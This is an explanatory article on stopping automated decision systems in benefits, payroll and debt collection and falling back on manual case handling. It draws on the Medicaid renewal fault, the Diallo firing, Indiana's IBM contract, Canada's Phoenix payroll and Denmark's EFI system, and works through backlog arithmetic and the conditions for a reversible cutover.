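# Halting automated decision systems and returning to manual work in HR and case handling

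## What it means to stop an automated decision system

An automated decision system is software that makes or largely determines a decision about a person. Public agencies use such systems to grant, refuse, cut or cancel benefits. Employers use them to run payroll, screen job applicants and sometimes dismiss people. In both settings, the software takes over part of case handling, which is the work of taking an application, claim or personnel matter from receipt to a decision and its review. Sometimes an agency or employer has to stop a system because it makes mistakes or a court forbids it, but new cases keep arriving.

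An automated decision system can be simple software. In *Rethinking the Loop*, a guide to human oversight of benefits software, Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban (2025) include programs that match records between two databases or add up points to set a benefit, alongside machine learning, because all of these go wrong in similar ways. Programmers mistranslate a rule into code, or the input data are bad, and no clerk remains to notice that a particular case doesn't fit. Such errors also reach more people than a clerk's would and are harder to trace, contest and fix. Canada's federal directive on automated decision-making is similarly broad. It applies to full or partial automation of administrative decisions, with AI or other technology, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Issued guide on the scope of the directive on automated decision-making*.

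California's government code uses a narrower definition, which the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 947* (2026) reproduces. It covers only computation "derived from machine learning, statistical modeling, data analytics, or artificial intelligence" and leaves out databases, calculators and tools that manage identity and access. The wider definition is more useful for understanding what stopping involves, because a system with no AI can be very hard to stop.

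### A benefits system and a dismissal system

Medicaid is the American public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, and the Children's Health Insurance Program (CHIP) covers children whose families earn somewhat too much to qualify for it. In 2023, after the pandemic, states resumed regular renewals of coverage. Federal rules require them to first check data they already hold, such as wage records, and to renew a person's coverage without paperwork if those data suffice. On 30 August 2023 the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency in charge, wrote to every state about a fault in this step. It believed that a number of states had programmed the check to run on the family instead of the individual (CMS, 2023).

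Children often qualify for Medicaid at incomes that rule out their parents. A state could have enough data to renew a child but not a parent, and so send the household a form asking about everyone. If the household did not return the form, the state disenrolled all of them, according to Maryland Matters' *Federal officials warn of inappropriate Medicaid terminations* (2023), which draws on the CMS letter. Three weeks after the letter, 30 states had reported the fault and nearly 500,000 people stood to regain their coverage, according to CMS's *Coverage for Half a Million Children and Families Will Be Reinstated* (2023).

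The BBC's *The man who was fired by a machine* (2018) describes the case of Ibrahim Diallo, who was eight months into a three-year contract at an office in Los Angeles when his key card stopped working. His employer had laid off his previous manager, who worked from home until he left and never renewed Diallo's contract in a new computer system. The new system therefore listed Diallo as a former employee and began sending orders to disable his card, alert security, and close his accounts in Windows and Jira (a program for tracking tasks). Each completed order triggered another. The next day two people walked him out of the building. Neither his manager nor her director could do anything about it, and they needed three weeks to find the cause.

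No learning algorithm was involved in Diallo's firing. The Conversation's *This man was fired by a computer* attributes it to "an old-fashioned and poorly designed system triggered by a human error" and suggests that AI might have done better. Perhaps it would have, but Diallo's director still could not have stopped a smarter system that had no way to be interrupted.

### Halting, holding, rolling back and reversing

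People who say "stop the system" may have any of four acts in mind:

- A halt stops a system, or one of its functions, from making or carrying out further decisions.
- A hold keeps a decision already made from taking effect until someone has checked it.
- A rollback returns to an earlier version of the software or to an earlier process.
- A reversal undoes a decision that has already taken effect. It is the main part of remediation, which means finding the people harmed by past decisions and reversing or compensating those decisions.

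Suppose a benefits agency learns on a Monday that its software has been cancelling the wrong people's coverage. Halting the software that day prevents new cancellations, but those issued the previous week will still take effect on the 31st unless someone holds them. Families who lost coverage in July stay uninsured until someone reverses those decisions. Reinstalling last year's version fixes only future decisions, and only if that version was sound.

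CMS told states with the Medicaid fault to pause "procedural" disenrolments (those for missing paperwork rather than a finding of ineligibility) for the people affected, reinstate the coverage already lost, adopt a CMS-approved stopgap, and repair the system. The pause is a halt and the reinstatement is a reversal. The American Medical Association's *Sept. 22, 2023* (2023) adds that reinstatement was to be retroactive, which matters to families with hospital bills from the weeks without coverage. Maryland suspended procedural terminations and restored coverage to 5,153 people under 19, Maryland Matters reported. CMS describes much the same sequence as its general practice when a state's eligibility system breaks federal rules, and it can withhold enhanced federal funding from a state that does not comply. The sequence does not include a rollback, and it isn't obvious that the states had a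 sound earlier version to return to.

Diallo later said, in an interview that the AI Incident Database keeps on file, that every automated system should come with "a big giant red button that says 'stop'". He was right, but the button would have helped him only on the first day. By the second day his card no longer worked and his accounts were closed, and by his account no order could re-enable the card. Stopping the system then would have left him half dismissed. He needed his employer to reverse the dismissal, but it had no procedure for that either, so it rehired him as a new employee, as he explains in a passage quoted in *HAL has entered the building* (2018). He had to set up his pay again and wait for a new card in the post, and he lost three weeks' wages.

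Holding Diallo's dismissal until a person had reviewed it would have helped him more than a way to switch the system off. California will require such a review by law from 1 July 2027. According to National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace*, an employer that relies primarily on an automated system's output to discipline or dismiss an employee must have a person corroborate the decision, using the underlying information or other evidence such as personnel files and witness interviews. If the reviewer cannot corroborate the output, the employer may not use it. Anyone who had opened Diallo's file would have seen that his contract had more than two years to run. However, the law probably would not cover a system as simple as the one that locked him out, given how California defines an automated system.

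Rolling back takes more preparation than the other acts because the organisation needs a validated process to return to, meaning a way of deciding that someone has tested and that the law or the responsible authority accepts. Some organisations have none, as happened in Arkansas in 2018 when a court order left the state with no approved way to award care. The usual protection is parallel running, which means operating the old and new processes side by side until the new one has been shown to work. This costs roughly as much as running two processes for as long as it lasts, so managers are understandably keen to end it.

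### What happens to people in the meantime

The interim state is what happens to a person while no decision is made, including whether they continue to be paid or keep their job. It depends almost entirely on the kind of decision the system was making.

When an automated system that cancels benefits or dismisses staff is halted, recipients keep their benefits and staff keep their jobs. Whoever pays the benefits or wages bears the cost. Some benefit money will go to people who no longer qualify, but the sum grows slowly, the agency can estimate it, and the people affected have no reason to complain. A halt of this kind, such as Australia's pause of penalties against jobseekers, can last for years while officials repair the software or debate whether to restore the function. Recipients can still be harmed if the agency later treats the extra payments as debts and asks for them back.

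Halting a system that grants benefits leaves applicants waiting with no existing benefit to fall back on. People tend to apply for income support when their money has run out or is about to, so their rent falls due within days or weeks of the halt, whether or not the system has been repaired. Someone who needs help with washing and eating needs it immediately. Any statutory deadline for deciding applications may well keep running too. A company likewise cannot leave payroll off past payday, although it can do without automated dismissals indefinitely.

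Often one piece of software does both jobs, so whoever stops it needs to know what happens to a record when no decision arrives. The Medicaid software renewed some people and led to the removal of others. Pausing the removals was safe, but pausing the entire renewal process would have been safe only if coverage continued by default past its end date. Where coverage lapses by default, switching off renewals ends it for everyone whose end date arrives, including people the faulty code would have renewed correctly. CMS asked for a pause in disenrolments but continued to recommend automatic renewal as one of the states' strongest tools. Diallo's dismissal shows how harmful a lapse by default can be. Nobody decided to end his contract, but it was not renewed, and the system treated the gap as a termination.

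An agency can choose to change the default. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban suggest that agencies consider presuming a positive decision during periods when they cannot oversee a system in time and applicants face delays. During a halt, applicants would then receive money while their cases are undecided, as existing recipients do. The agency would risk paying some people who turn out not to qualify. That risk seems worth taking for a weekly food benefit, but it is harder to justify for a large lump sum, which the agency may never recover. The approach does not work for hiring, because an employer cannot presume that every applicant got the job.

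### What staff need to take over

If the presumption is unavailable, people have to decide the cases. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban write that when a system stops working as intended or causes unforeseen harm, staff "must be able to efficiently move to a human-only process". A manual fallback needs staff, skill, instructions, access to records, and legal authority to decide.

Agencies that return to manual work are most obviously short of staff, because they often bought the software to manage with fewer people. The guide advises agencies to be extremely cautious about adopting a system if they lack the people to oversee it in the long run, which includes the capacity to decommission it. Experienced caseworkers also suffer skill erosion, gradually losing the ability to do tasks that software has taken over, and colleagues who joined after the software arrived may never have decided a case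 unaided. Training would help, but according to the guide, nobody yet knows quite what training people need to intervene in automated decisions.

Written instructions can go out of date without anyone noticing. When a rule changes, a programmer updates the code, but the paper manual may still describe the rule as it stood when the agency bought the system. Under the guide, staff should be able to see both the raw data a claimant entered and the system's interpretation of it. Staff need the raw data during a halt because they can't redo an assessment by hand from a score alone. If the data are stored in the halted system, staff must still be able to read them.

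Authority to decide is the easiest thing to forget. The guide's example is a decision about the level of care a person receives, where the caseworker may have the power to set a new level or only to adjust the system's figure by a certain margin. A caseworker who can only adjust the figure has nothing to adjust once the system stops producing it. If a regulation names the software's assessment as the basis for the award, even a sensible decision by an experienced nurse might have no legal force.

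Having more than enough of one thing that manual work requires does not make up for lacking another. For example, fifty skilled caseworkers cannot clear any cases if they have no authority to decide them.

### How fast the backlog grows and how slowly it shrinks

Two formulas give the rough size of the problem:

backlog = (arrivals − manual capacity) × days

clearing time = backlog ÷ (capacity after restart − arrivals)

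A hypothetical agency receives 1,000 cases every working day. With the software off, its staff can decide 300 a day, so the backlog grows by 700 a day and reaches 14,000 after a halt of 20 working days. After the restart, the agency can decide 1,200 cases a day, but 1,000 of those decisions are needed to keep up with new cases. The backlog therefore falls by 200 a day and takes 70 working days to clear. Each further day of halt would add 3.5 working days to that time.

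| Change to the example | Backlog | Working days to clear |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 14,000 | 70 |
| Staff can decide no cases by hand | 20,000 | 100 |
| Staff can decide 600 a day by hand | 8,000 | 40 |
| 1,500 decisions a day after restart | 14,000 | 28 |
| 1,100 decisions a day after restart | 14,000 | 140 |
| 1,000 decisions a day after restart | 14,000 | never |

Planning for a halt tends to focus on the halt itself, but capacity after the restart deserves more attention. As the lower rows show, a modest change in that capacity affects the clearing time more than doubling the manual staff does. The restarted software could process 14,000 cases overnight, but an agency that has just halted a system for making errors will want people to check its output, so the number of checkers limits capacity.

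If there was no queue before the halt and staff take cases in order of arrival, the longest wait is about 14 working days, even with a clearing time of 70 days. That wait falls on people who apply around the sixth day of the halt, and someone who applies on the day of the restart still waits nearly 12 working days. Such a delay does little harm when the case is a review that might cancel a benefit. But for someone awaiting a first payment of income support, it can mean close to three weeks without money, which is a reason to use the 300 manual decisions a day for the most urgent cases and not simply the oldest.

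The formulas also assume that arrivals hold steady, which is optimistic because people who hear nothing apply again or appeal. If that pushes arrivals up to 1,100 a day after the restart, the clearing time doubles to 140 working days. Remediation also draws on the same staff. If the agency reopens 10,000 past decisions, and each takes as long as a new case, the clearing time rises from the original 70 working days to 120.

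## Indiana and Canada remove the old process before the new one works (2006 to 2016)

A cutover is the point at which an organisation switches cases from its old process to a new one. It is reversible if the organisation can switch back when the new process fails. Indiana automated its welfare offices under a contract signed in 2006, and the Canadian government replaced its payroll software in 2016. Both had serious problems almost immediately. Indiana returned decisions to local staff after three years. Canada had no working way to return to its old process, and in 2026 it still pays its employees with the software that failed.

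### Indiana moves welfare decisions to call centres

People in Indiana who wanted food stamps or Medicaid used to meet a caseworker, and staff in county welfare offices decided whether they qualified. Governor Mitch Daniels called this "America's worst welfare system" and complained of high error rates, fraud, waste and poor service. In December 2006 his administration signed a ten-year, $1.3 billion contract with IBM to replace it, according to the state supreme court's ruling on the contract, *State of Indiana v. International Business Machines Corporation* (Justice David, 2016). People would apply online or by telephone, staff in central service centres would process the applications, and scanned documents would replace paper files.

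The writer Virginia Eubanks described the results in a 2013 essay. Documents were lost or became illegible during faxing and scanning. The centres booked telephone interviews in two-hour slots but called hours or even days late. Applicants who missed the call could lose their claim for "failure to cooperate". Sheila Purdue, who is deaf, was refused food stamps and Medicaid because she could not complete a telephone interview, a problem that a caseworker meeting her in person would presumably have noticed. An 80-year-old woman lost her Medicaid because she did not call a hotline while she was in hospital with heart failure.

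Eubanks adds that performance targets rewarded speed, so staff closed cases for "failure to cooperate" to reduce the backlog. A falling backlog was therefore weak evidence that the centres were coping.

The data on errors are poor. Eubanks reports that more than 700,000 people were denied help in the first three years, but that total does not separate people who qualified from people who did not, and applications more than doubled over that time. The trial judge found that IBM was "consistently missing the mark" on certain timeliness measures. The contract also set strict accuracy measures, but they applied only once every county had moved to the new process. That never happened, so Indiana extended the system from county to county without the measures that would have shown whether it was deciding cases correctly.

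The contract provided for a gradual rollout. IBM started with twelve counties, where call-centre problems and late decisions appeared immediately, but the state still approved expansion. The new process eventually reached 59 of Indiana's 92 counties. Meanwhile, as David recounts, the recession more than doubled unemployment, floods hit the state, and officials expanded IBM's work eleven times. IBM had some bad luck, but a benefits agency gets its heaviest demand in a recession and needs a process that can handle it.

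### Indiana gives decisions back to local offices

In March 2009 the state sent IBM a list of 36 faults, including long waits, misfiled scans, high staff turnover and late decisions. CMS, the federal Medicaid agency, then complained that people were being wrongly disenrolled, and that those refused were not being properly told about their right to appeal. By September IBM had improved the technology and added staff, but the state's welfare secretary said that applications were moving no faster. In October she gave IBM notice of termination, and the contract ended on 14 December 2009.

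Indiana said it ended IBM's contract because of repeated failures on quality and timeliness. IBM argued in court that officials really objected to the loss of face-to-face contact, which was part of their own design. IBM may have been partly right, since Eubanks notes that state senators were considering a bill to put a caseworker in every township office. The trial judge blamed both sides, saying "Neither party deserves to win this case" (Law360, 2012). He found no material breach by IBM, but the state supreme court reversed that finding in 2016 and held that the state's motives were irrelevant.

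The replacement, which officials called the hybrid or "Plan B", moved eligibility decisions back to local offices, where staff again met claimants in person. Indiana kept most of the new technology, including online applications and electronic files, so it did not have to convert its electronic records back to paper. It also still had local offices to return the work to, and 33 counties had never switched.

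Getting out was still expensive. The state took over IBM's subcontracts and kept some of its equipment. The courts credited IBM with about $49.5 million for these, against the $128 million in damages that IBM owed the state, according to the Indiana Supreme Court (2019). One justice, dissenting in part, described the hybrid system as more expensive than the process in the contract, according to Case Clips (2019), the Indiana courts' digest of rulings.

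### Canada cuts its pay advisers first

In 2009 the Canadian government was paying 290,000 employees through a 40-year-old system that depended heavily on manual work. About 2,000 pay advisers entered changes such as promotions and parental leave, answered employees' questions and corrected mistakes, according to the Office of the Auditor General of Canada's *Phoenix Pay Problems* (2017). The government decided to replace the software with Phoenix, a commercial product that IBM would help customise, and to move the pay work of 46 departments and agencies to a single centre in Miramichi, New Brunswick. By early 2016 it had replaced about 1,200 adviser posts in those organisations with 460 advisers and 90 support staff at Miramichi. The other 55 departments and agencies kept their roughly 800 advisers.

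The plan depended on how many employees' files one adviser could handle. The Office of the Auditor General of Canada's *Building and Implementing the Phoenix Pay System* (2018) gives the numbers:

| Stage | Files per adviser |
|---|---|
| Before centralisation | 184 |
| Forecast after centralisation | 200 |
| Forecast once Phoenix was running | 400 |
| Actual at Miramichi, July 2015 | about 150 |

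The 46 organisations had 184,000 employees, so 460 advisers were enough only if each handled 400 files. At 150 files each, the government would have needed about 1,230 advisers, roughly the number of posts it had just abolished. Many experienced advisers had not moved to Miramichi, and their replacements were still learning.

Managers knew the July 2015 figure seven months before launch but did not change the forecast or the hiring. Outstanding pay requests at Miramichi had already grown from about 41,800 in January 2015 to 95,600 a year later, before anyone there had used Phoenix to pay an employee. Some of that growth came from departments transferring their files, but the Office of the Auditor General of Canada also attributes part of it to centralisation itself.

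### Phoenix goes live

The project's executives also cut down the software. IBM's price for building Phoenix was $274 million, but the approved budget was $155 million. Instead of asking for more money, the executives removed or postponed more than 100 functions, including the processing of retroactive pay. In June 2015 they cancelled a pilot in one department because Phoenix had major defects. They moved 34 departments and agencies to Phoenix on 24 February 2016 and the other 67 on 21 April. The whole government then depended on Phoenix, and the old system was in effect retired.

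By the end of April Miramichi had about 206,000 outstanding requests, and by June 2017 it had 494,500. The centre processed more requests than it received in only two of the sixteen months after launch. By the backlog formula, a queue never clears while requests arrive faster than they are processed. The Office of the Auditor General of Canada also sampled payslips and found pay errors for about 30 per cent of employees in April 2016 and 51 per cent a year later. In June 2017 the government owed 51,000 employees a total of $228 million and had overpaid 59,000 others by $295 million.

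Staff did a great deal by hand to keep people paid:

- Phoenix could not automatically apply the shift rules for nurses, prison officers and coast guard crews, so departments worked out much of that pay outside it.
- Entering some kinds of data while Phoenix was calculating pay caused errors, so advisers were locked out of parts of the system for about five working days in every ten. The manual workaround caused further problems.
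- Almost 40 per cent of the pay rises due under new union agreements needed manual processing.
- Some employees needed emergency salary advances. The department running Phoenix left requests connected with these out of its published backlog, although someone still had to process them.

The auditors give no total for the emergency advances. An advance lets the recipient buy food, but an adviser must later reconcile it, which adds to the work that caused the delay.

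The department then began to rebuild what it had dismantled. It hired 315 advisers for new pay offices around the country, trained staff in some departments to enter pay changes themselves, and added 90 advisers at Miramichi. Across government, departments had hired, planned to hire or reassigned close to 1,400 people to deal with pay problems. Like Indiana, Canada was bringing back local staff while keeping the new technology. But Indiana's local staff could make the decision themselves, while Canada's still had to get a correct payment out of Phoenix.

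### Why Canada could not go back

The government lost most of its options when it cut pay adviser posts, well before it launched Phoenix. In January 2016, officials told senior civil servants that postponing Phoenix would be risky because there were too few pay advisers and too little money to keep the old system running. They were probably right. By then, the government depended on software it had not finished testing. It had cut the posts to save about $70 million a year, and those savings depended on Phoenix doubling each adviser's output.

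The data also made it harder to return to the old system. Before a payroll cutover, programmers convert each employee's record from the old format to the new one. Unless they also write a conversion in the other direction, the old records start to become outdated on the first day. Suppose a department moves in February and promotes someone in March. The promotion exists only in the new system, so if the department goes back in June, somebody has to enter it again in the old one, along with every other change since February. According to the Office of the Auditor General of Canada, departments had warned in January 2016 that errors in the data transferred to Phoenix put hundreds of employees at risk of wrong pay or none. The auditors found no evidence that anyone helped the departments fix those errors, and they describe no way to move data back. With 206,000 requests already waiting by the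 end of April, re-entering months of changes by hand was hardly realistic.

Parallel running would have dealt with much of this. In a payroll, it works roughly as follows:

1. Staff enter every change in both systems.
2. Both systems calculate each employee's pay for the same period, but only the old one pays anybody.
3. Staff compare the results employee by employee and trace each difference to a fault in the new program, a badly converted record or an old mistake that nobody had noticed.
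4. They correct the faults and repeat the exercise until the results agree, within a limit set beforehand, for several pay periods in a row.
5. The new system takes over the payments, while the old one continues to calculate for a few more periods in case it is needed.

The old records stay current throughout, so the organisation can return to them at any time. It also learns how often the old system was wrong and can judge the new one against that. Canada had no such comparison. The department took four months to recognise that it had a serious problem and about another year to understand it better.

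The government had hired Gartner, a consultancy, to assess readiness. On 11 February 2016, thirteen days before launch, Gartner recommended parallel running and starting with a few departments whose pay was simple. The project's executives went ahead without considering the report. By then they could hardly have followed the advice without delaying the launch, because parallel running roughly doubles data entry and staff in Miramichi could not keep up with entering the data once.

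The contingency plan mostly covered Phoenix outages, of the kind that payroll suppliers have and then repair. Instead, Phoenix ran but paid people the wrong amounts. In all but one of the plan's scenarios, the department would keep Phoenix running while it looked for a solution. Nobody had tested the plan, and other departments received it less than a week before launch, with a request to write their own.

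Keeping the advisers would not have been enough. The Office of the Auditor General of Canada examined two organisations that had kept their own pay staff, and both still had significant difficulty getting timely and accurate information into Phoenix. Those staff had no other system to use instead. Statistics Canada did better for one group, the temporary workers on the 2016 census, because it kept paying them through its existing system.

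### What makes a cutover reversible

These failures suggest six conditions for a reversible cutover, and an organisation needs all of them.

| Condition | Indiana in 2009 | Canada in April 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| The old process is still running somewhere | Yes, in 33 of 92 counties | No, all 101 organisations had moved |
| Enough people can still operate it | Partly: local offices were open, but IBM's project had high staff turnover | No, at least for the 46 centralised organisations |
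| Records can move back, or work in both processes | Mostly, because the hybrid used the new electronic files | No documented route back |
| Someone has compared the new results with the old | A pilot, but no accuracy measures in force | No pilot and no parallel run |
| Someone has the authority to go back, and a rule for when | Authority yes, through the right to end the contract; no evident rule | No, the plan was to keep Phoenix running |
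| There is money to run both for a time | Unclear; the exit led to years of litigation | No, by the officials' own account |

Indiana meets enough of these to explain why it could recover, though slowly. Its pilot exposed the faults in twelve counties, and the state could have stopped there. A rule set in advance might have helped, such as adding no more counties until the first twelve had met the deadlines for three months. Without one, officials had to admit failure to stop the project, and they were still praising it in public at the end of 2008.

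Parallel running is also harder for welfare decisions than for payroll, because an agency can't sensibly interview every claimant twice. But experienced caseworkers could have decided a random sample of cases again from the documents, with a phone call where needed. A few hundred refusals for "failure to cooperate" would have been a good place to start.

### Did the savings justify the cuts?

The old processes did have faults. Canada's system was four decades old and required staff to enter the same data more than once. In Indiana, the trial judge found that the IBM project had significantly cut administrative costs, ended "rampant" fraud, and dramatically improved the rate at which welfare recipients took part in work programmes. The supreme court did not dispute these benefits when it ruled against IBM, but held that they had no bearing on whether IBM had broken the contract.

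Even so, the Indiana findings are weak support for removing caseworkers. The supreme court's opinion gives no figures for the savings or the fraud. Refusing eligible people because they missed a phone call also reduces spending, so lower costs alone don't show that the process worked well. The hybrid also kept the electronic files and online applications that had made applying easier, which suggests that the state could have had those without taking decisions away from local offices.

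Canada's figures are clearer, and they do not support the cuts. The government had expected to save $210 million over the three financial years to 2018–19. It instead expected to spend $540 million fixing pay problems. The Office of the Auditor General of Canada thought that sum too low because it did not include the cost of making Phoenix work as intended. The 46 organisations had lost a net total of about 650 posts, and the repair effort needed more than twice that many people. By the tenth anniversary of the launch, Canada had spent about $5 billion launching and fixing Phoenix, according to Castanet's *Phoenix pay errors continue to haunt public service a decade after launch*.

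The Canadian government could have foreseen this. The health department in Queensland, Australia, launched a faulty payroll system for 78,000 employees in March 2010, more than a year before Canada hired IBM. Recovering from the failure eventually took over 1,000 staff and contractors and cost more than C$1.2 billion.

### The backlog and the replacement in 2026

At the latest count, on 25 February 2026, 216,000 pay transactions were overdue, and 45 per cent of these were more than a year old, according to CityNews' *Public servant 'scared' to retire due to problems with Phoenix pay system* (2026). That is less than half the recent peak of 447,080 given in the Office of the Auditor General of Canada's *Opportunity to address risks before launching the government's new pay system*. The June 2017 figure of 494,500 isn't directly comparable because it included all outstanding requests, not only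 overdue ones. By 25 March 2026, the total number of transactions waiting at the pay centre, overdue or not, had fallen 65 per cent from its peak, according to the Government of Canada's *Standing Committee on Public Accounts* (2026).

The government has recently put much of its effort into the oldest cases. It set out to close 102,600 cases more than a year old between April 2025 and June 2026, and had closed 72 per cent by the end of December, according to the Government of Canada's *Integrated strategy for human resources and pay*. The number of newer cases seems to be growing. In September 2025, about 78,000 overdue transactions were less than a year old, and the February figures imply about 119,000, if the two counts use the same definitions. Employees also continue to face debts from old mistakes. Karine Chawla, who works for the transport department, told The Canadian Press that the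 government says she still owes $35,000 for overpayments going back to 2017.

Canada has chosen Dayforce to replace Phoenix. The Office of the Auditor General of Canada's *Modernizing the Pay System* (2026) puts the preliminary cost at more than $4.2 billion, excluding the cost to departments of moving. Three departments and agencies are due to switch in 2027 and the rest will follow in waves, with both systems operating until everyone has moved. This is a clear improvement on 2016, because Phoenix will still be running if the first wave goes badly. However, it counts as parallel running only if both systems calculate pay for the same employees, and a department that has switched will be able to return to Phoenix only if someone keeps its Phoenix records up to date.

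In January 2026 the government shortened the schedule by about three years, partly to avoid the cost and complexity of running two systems for so long. All departments should now be on Dayforce by March 2031, according to The Canadian Press' *Phoenix backlog needs to be cleared to avoid errors in new system* (2026). The change leaves less time to clear the backlog, and any errors still in it could carry over into Dayforce. The government does not want to transfer any case more than a year old, but in February it had about 97,000 of them.

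## Denmark switches off automated debt collection (2015 onwards)

In 2015 SKAT, the Danish tax authority, suspended automated debt collection because government lawyers had found that some of it was unlawful. It did so even though it was in much the same position as Canada, which kept Phoenix running because it had nothing to go back to. SKAT's staff then had to collect debts by hand from records full of errors.

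### What EFI did

SKAT collected unpaid tax and also debts owed to about 800 other bodies, including municipalities, utilities and the police. In September 2013 it began to use EFI (*Et Fælles Inddrivelsessystem*, "a shared collection system") for this work, together with a linked system called DMI, which held claims. EFI had four main functions:

- It calculated how much each debtor could afford to pay.
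- It imposed payment plans on people who had not agreed to one.
- It started wage deductions, which take a fixed percentage of a debtor's net income, after four weeks' notice.
- It set debts off against money the state owed the debtor, such as a tax refund.

EFI also had to record when each claim expired. Most debts to the Danish state lapse after three years, though some last five or ten. SKAT can usually interrupt that period by taking a formal step such as a wage deduction. If it doesn't act in time, the debtor no longer has to pay.

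### SKAT launches EFI with known errors

SKAT wound down collection from April 2013 and closed it completely in August to move 19.1 million claims against 600,000 debtors into EFI, according to *Beretning til Statsrevisorerne om SKATs forvaltning af restancer* (2014), a report by Rigsrevisionen, the Danish national audit office. SKAT knew that some of the old data were wrong. Many claims had a missing or doubtful expiry date, so staff gave them all a fictitious one, 30 April 2014. They assumed that EFI would be finished by then and would handle expiry automatically, but it was not finished. The transfer also introduced errors, duplicating some claims and listing others at the original debt instead of the balance still owed.

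Because SKAT launched EFI in stages, staff had to do the work of the missing functions by hand. SKAT had not planned how many people this would take, or for how long. That autumn it cut 360 full-time posts, 99 of them in collection. A year later, the collection division had about 1,200 posts. In January 2014 SKAT lent the division 60 people for three months, the equivalent of 15 full-time posts.

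Staff had to manually protect 919,000 claims from expiring in the second half of 2014, and they expected to protect another 1,327,000 in the first half of 2015. From September to December 2014, a year before the halt, SKAT assigned 80 per cent of the division's resources to fixing problems and left 20 per cent for collecting debts.

### What the government's lawyers found

The tax ministry then commissioned two reviews. The consultancy Accenture (2015) analysed the technology, organisation and data of EFI and DMI between February and September. Kammeradvokaten, the government's law firm, examined whether the software collected debts lawfully. It published its findings on 8 September 2015 in Kammeradvokaten's *Rapport om legalitetsanalyse af EFI-delsystemfunktionaliteter, Lønindeholdelse, Tvungne Betalingsordninger, og Betalingsevneberegning Budget* (2015). The main faults were these:

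- EFI calculated ability to pay for everyone on record, including people who had paid off their debts or never had any. This broke data protection law.
- The calculations did not use fully current income data, or all the income data SKAT held.
- EFI imposed payment plans without first letting debtors comment on the information behind them. That right is such a basic safeguard in Danish law that all of these decisions were in principle invalid.
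- In some cases EFI withheld more pay than it had told the debtor it would, or kept withholding pay after the debt was settled.
- EFI set expired debts off against money owed to debtors without any check. By the system's own records, 3.9 per cent of all claims had expired, which would be roughly 800,000.

The wage-deduction errors probably affected few people. The faults in payment plans and in calculating ability to pay were serious and widespread.

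SKAT had tried to correct some faults by hand, with only partial success. For example, a debtor who disagreed with EFI's calculation could send in a household budget, but EFI could not process budgets properly, and collection from that person stalled until someone dealt with the budget. About 4,000 budgets were waiting, the oldest since June 2014. Staff were taking the newest first, so the people who had waited longest had little chance of an answer. Kammeradvokaten also warned that needing so many manual corrections was a significant source of error.

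SKAT suspended automated collection that month. According to *Rapport*, a DKNYT news item drawing on the newspaper Berlingske, Accenture had already described fundamental, irreparable faults in a draft of its report and advised SKAT to stop using both systems in the short term.

### SMI takes over by hand

The government created a temporary organisation, SMI (*SKAT Midlertidige Inddrivelse*, "SKAT's temporary collection"). The tax minister, Karsten Lauritzen, told parliament in Lauritzen and Monefeldt's *FIU Alm.del endeligt svar på spørgsmål 131* (2015) that SMI would clean up the data and collect debts, largely through manual case handling, while the ministry built a new system, due by 2019. He gave no staff number, so the best available guide to the size of the workforce is the 1,200 posts in the old collection division.

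What SMI could collect depended on whether each claim was still legally enforceable. Skatteministeriet's *Redegørelse om Ét Fælles Inddrivelsessystem* (2015), the tax ministry's own account of the failure, sorts the claims as they stood in August 2015:

| Claims | Number (millions) | Face value (DKK billion) | Estimated chance of being enforceable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found enforceable | 3.6 | 12.9 | 99% |
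| Potentially enforceable | 9.1 | 17.0 | 98% |
| Enforceability could not be settled | 7.5 | 34.3 | 81% |
| In insolvency proceedings | 0.3 | 10.0 | 85% |

SMI could safely begin with the 3.6 million claims found enforceable. The 7.5 million unsettled claims were the main problem, because they made up almost half the total by value. They had an 81 per cent chance of being valid, but SMI's staff did not know which ones were invalid, and a public authority can't take money from someone's wages on those odds.

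Checking all 7.5 million claims by hand was not realistic. At an optimistic ten minutes each, it would have taken 1.25 million hours, or more than 800 people working for a year. Most of that effort would have been wasted on small claims. About 6.6 million of the unsettled claims had an estimated market value of DKK 2,000 (about €270) or less, and they averaged only DKK 316. Some 210,000 claims worth more than DKK 10,000 each made up two thirds of the group's value, and 140 people could check those in a year, even at an hour each.

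This is a strong argument for checking the large claims and writing off most of the small ones. The ministry's plans did include writing off doubtful claims. Write-offs are unfair to people who paid similar debts on time, but it makes little sense to spend an hour's salary checking a debt worth DKK 316.

### Why damaged data obstructs manual work

A caseworker who opened one of these files had to establish whether the debt existed, how much was still owed, and whether it had expired, any of which could be difficult.

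Proof of the debt was sometimes missing. EFI did not check whether municipalities had attached the required documents when they registered a debt, and nobody could collect the debt without those documents, according to IT-Universitetet's *Derfor fejlede tre store offentlige it-projekter*, which draws on the software researcher Søren Lauesen. The balance could be wrong because of the 2013 transfer. The expiry date might be one of the fictitious ones, which would look like any other on the screen.

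Even a genuine date could be wrong, because it depended on whether SKAT's earlier decisions were valid. Suppose a three-year limitation period began in January 2012, and EFI ordered a wage deduction in November 2014. If the decision was valid, it interrupted the period and the debt could still be collected. But EFI sometimes failed to send the notice because it found no valid address in the population register, even when the debtor had given SKAT another one. If that made the decision invalid, the debt expired in January 2015, and every krone deducted afterwards was taken unlawfully. Caseworkers therefore had to investigate how SKAT had handled a debt before deciding what to do about it. This required knowing what the software had done, but Kammeradvokaten found little or no accurate documentation of how it worked in practice.

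In many manual fallbacks, staff are slow but can reach the right answer. At SMI, even skilled staff with plenty of time could be unable to tell whether a person owed the money.

Switching EFI off did not bring back the earlier process, because Denmark had met almost none of the conditions for a reversible cutover. SKAT had used several systems before 2013 and had merged their contents into one. Even if SKAT had kept the old systems' records, they would have been two years out of date, and many of the errors had come from them. Municipalities had once used their own bailiffs, who knew the cases, to collect debts owed to them, but that work had moved to SKAT.

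Parliament passed a law postponing the expiry of claims, and by 2021 it had extended the postponement to 2024. Without this, more claims would have lapsed each month while staff worked through the files. But debtors remained liable for debts that would otherwise have expired.

### Repaying people who did not owe the money

Gældsstyrelsen, the agency that later took over debt collection, reviewed payments made between 1 September 2013 and 7 September 2015 on debts that may already have expired. According to its *In case of debt collection errors*, the people concerned were to hear from the agency by 1 May 2018, more than two and a half years after the halt. Anyone who had paid an expired debt would get the money back with interest, unless the agency chose to put it towards their other public debts.

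The agency reopens a case on its own initiative only if it collected at least DKK 3,000 in total. Like writing off small claims, this threshold saves a great deal of work, but it is harder to defend because the state made the mistake, and DKK 3,000 is a lot of money to someone whose wages the state was already docking. The agency gives no total for repayments, so we can't tell how much of the wrongly collected money it returned.

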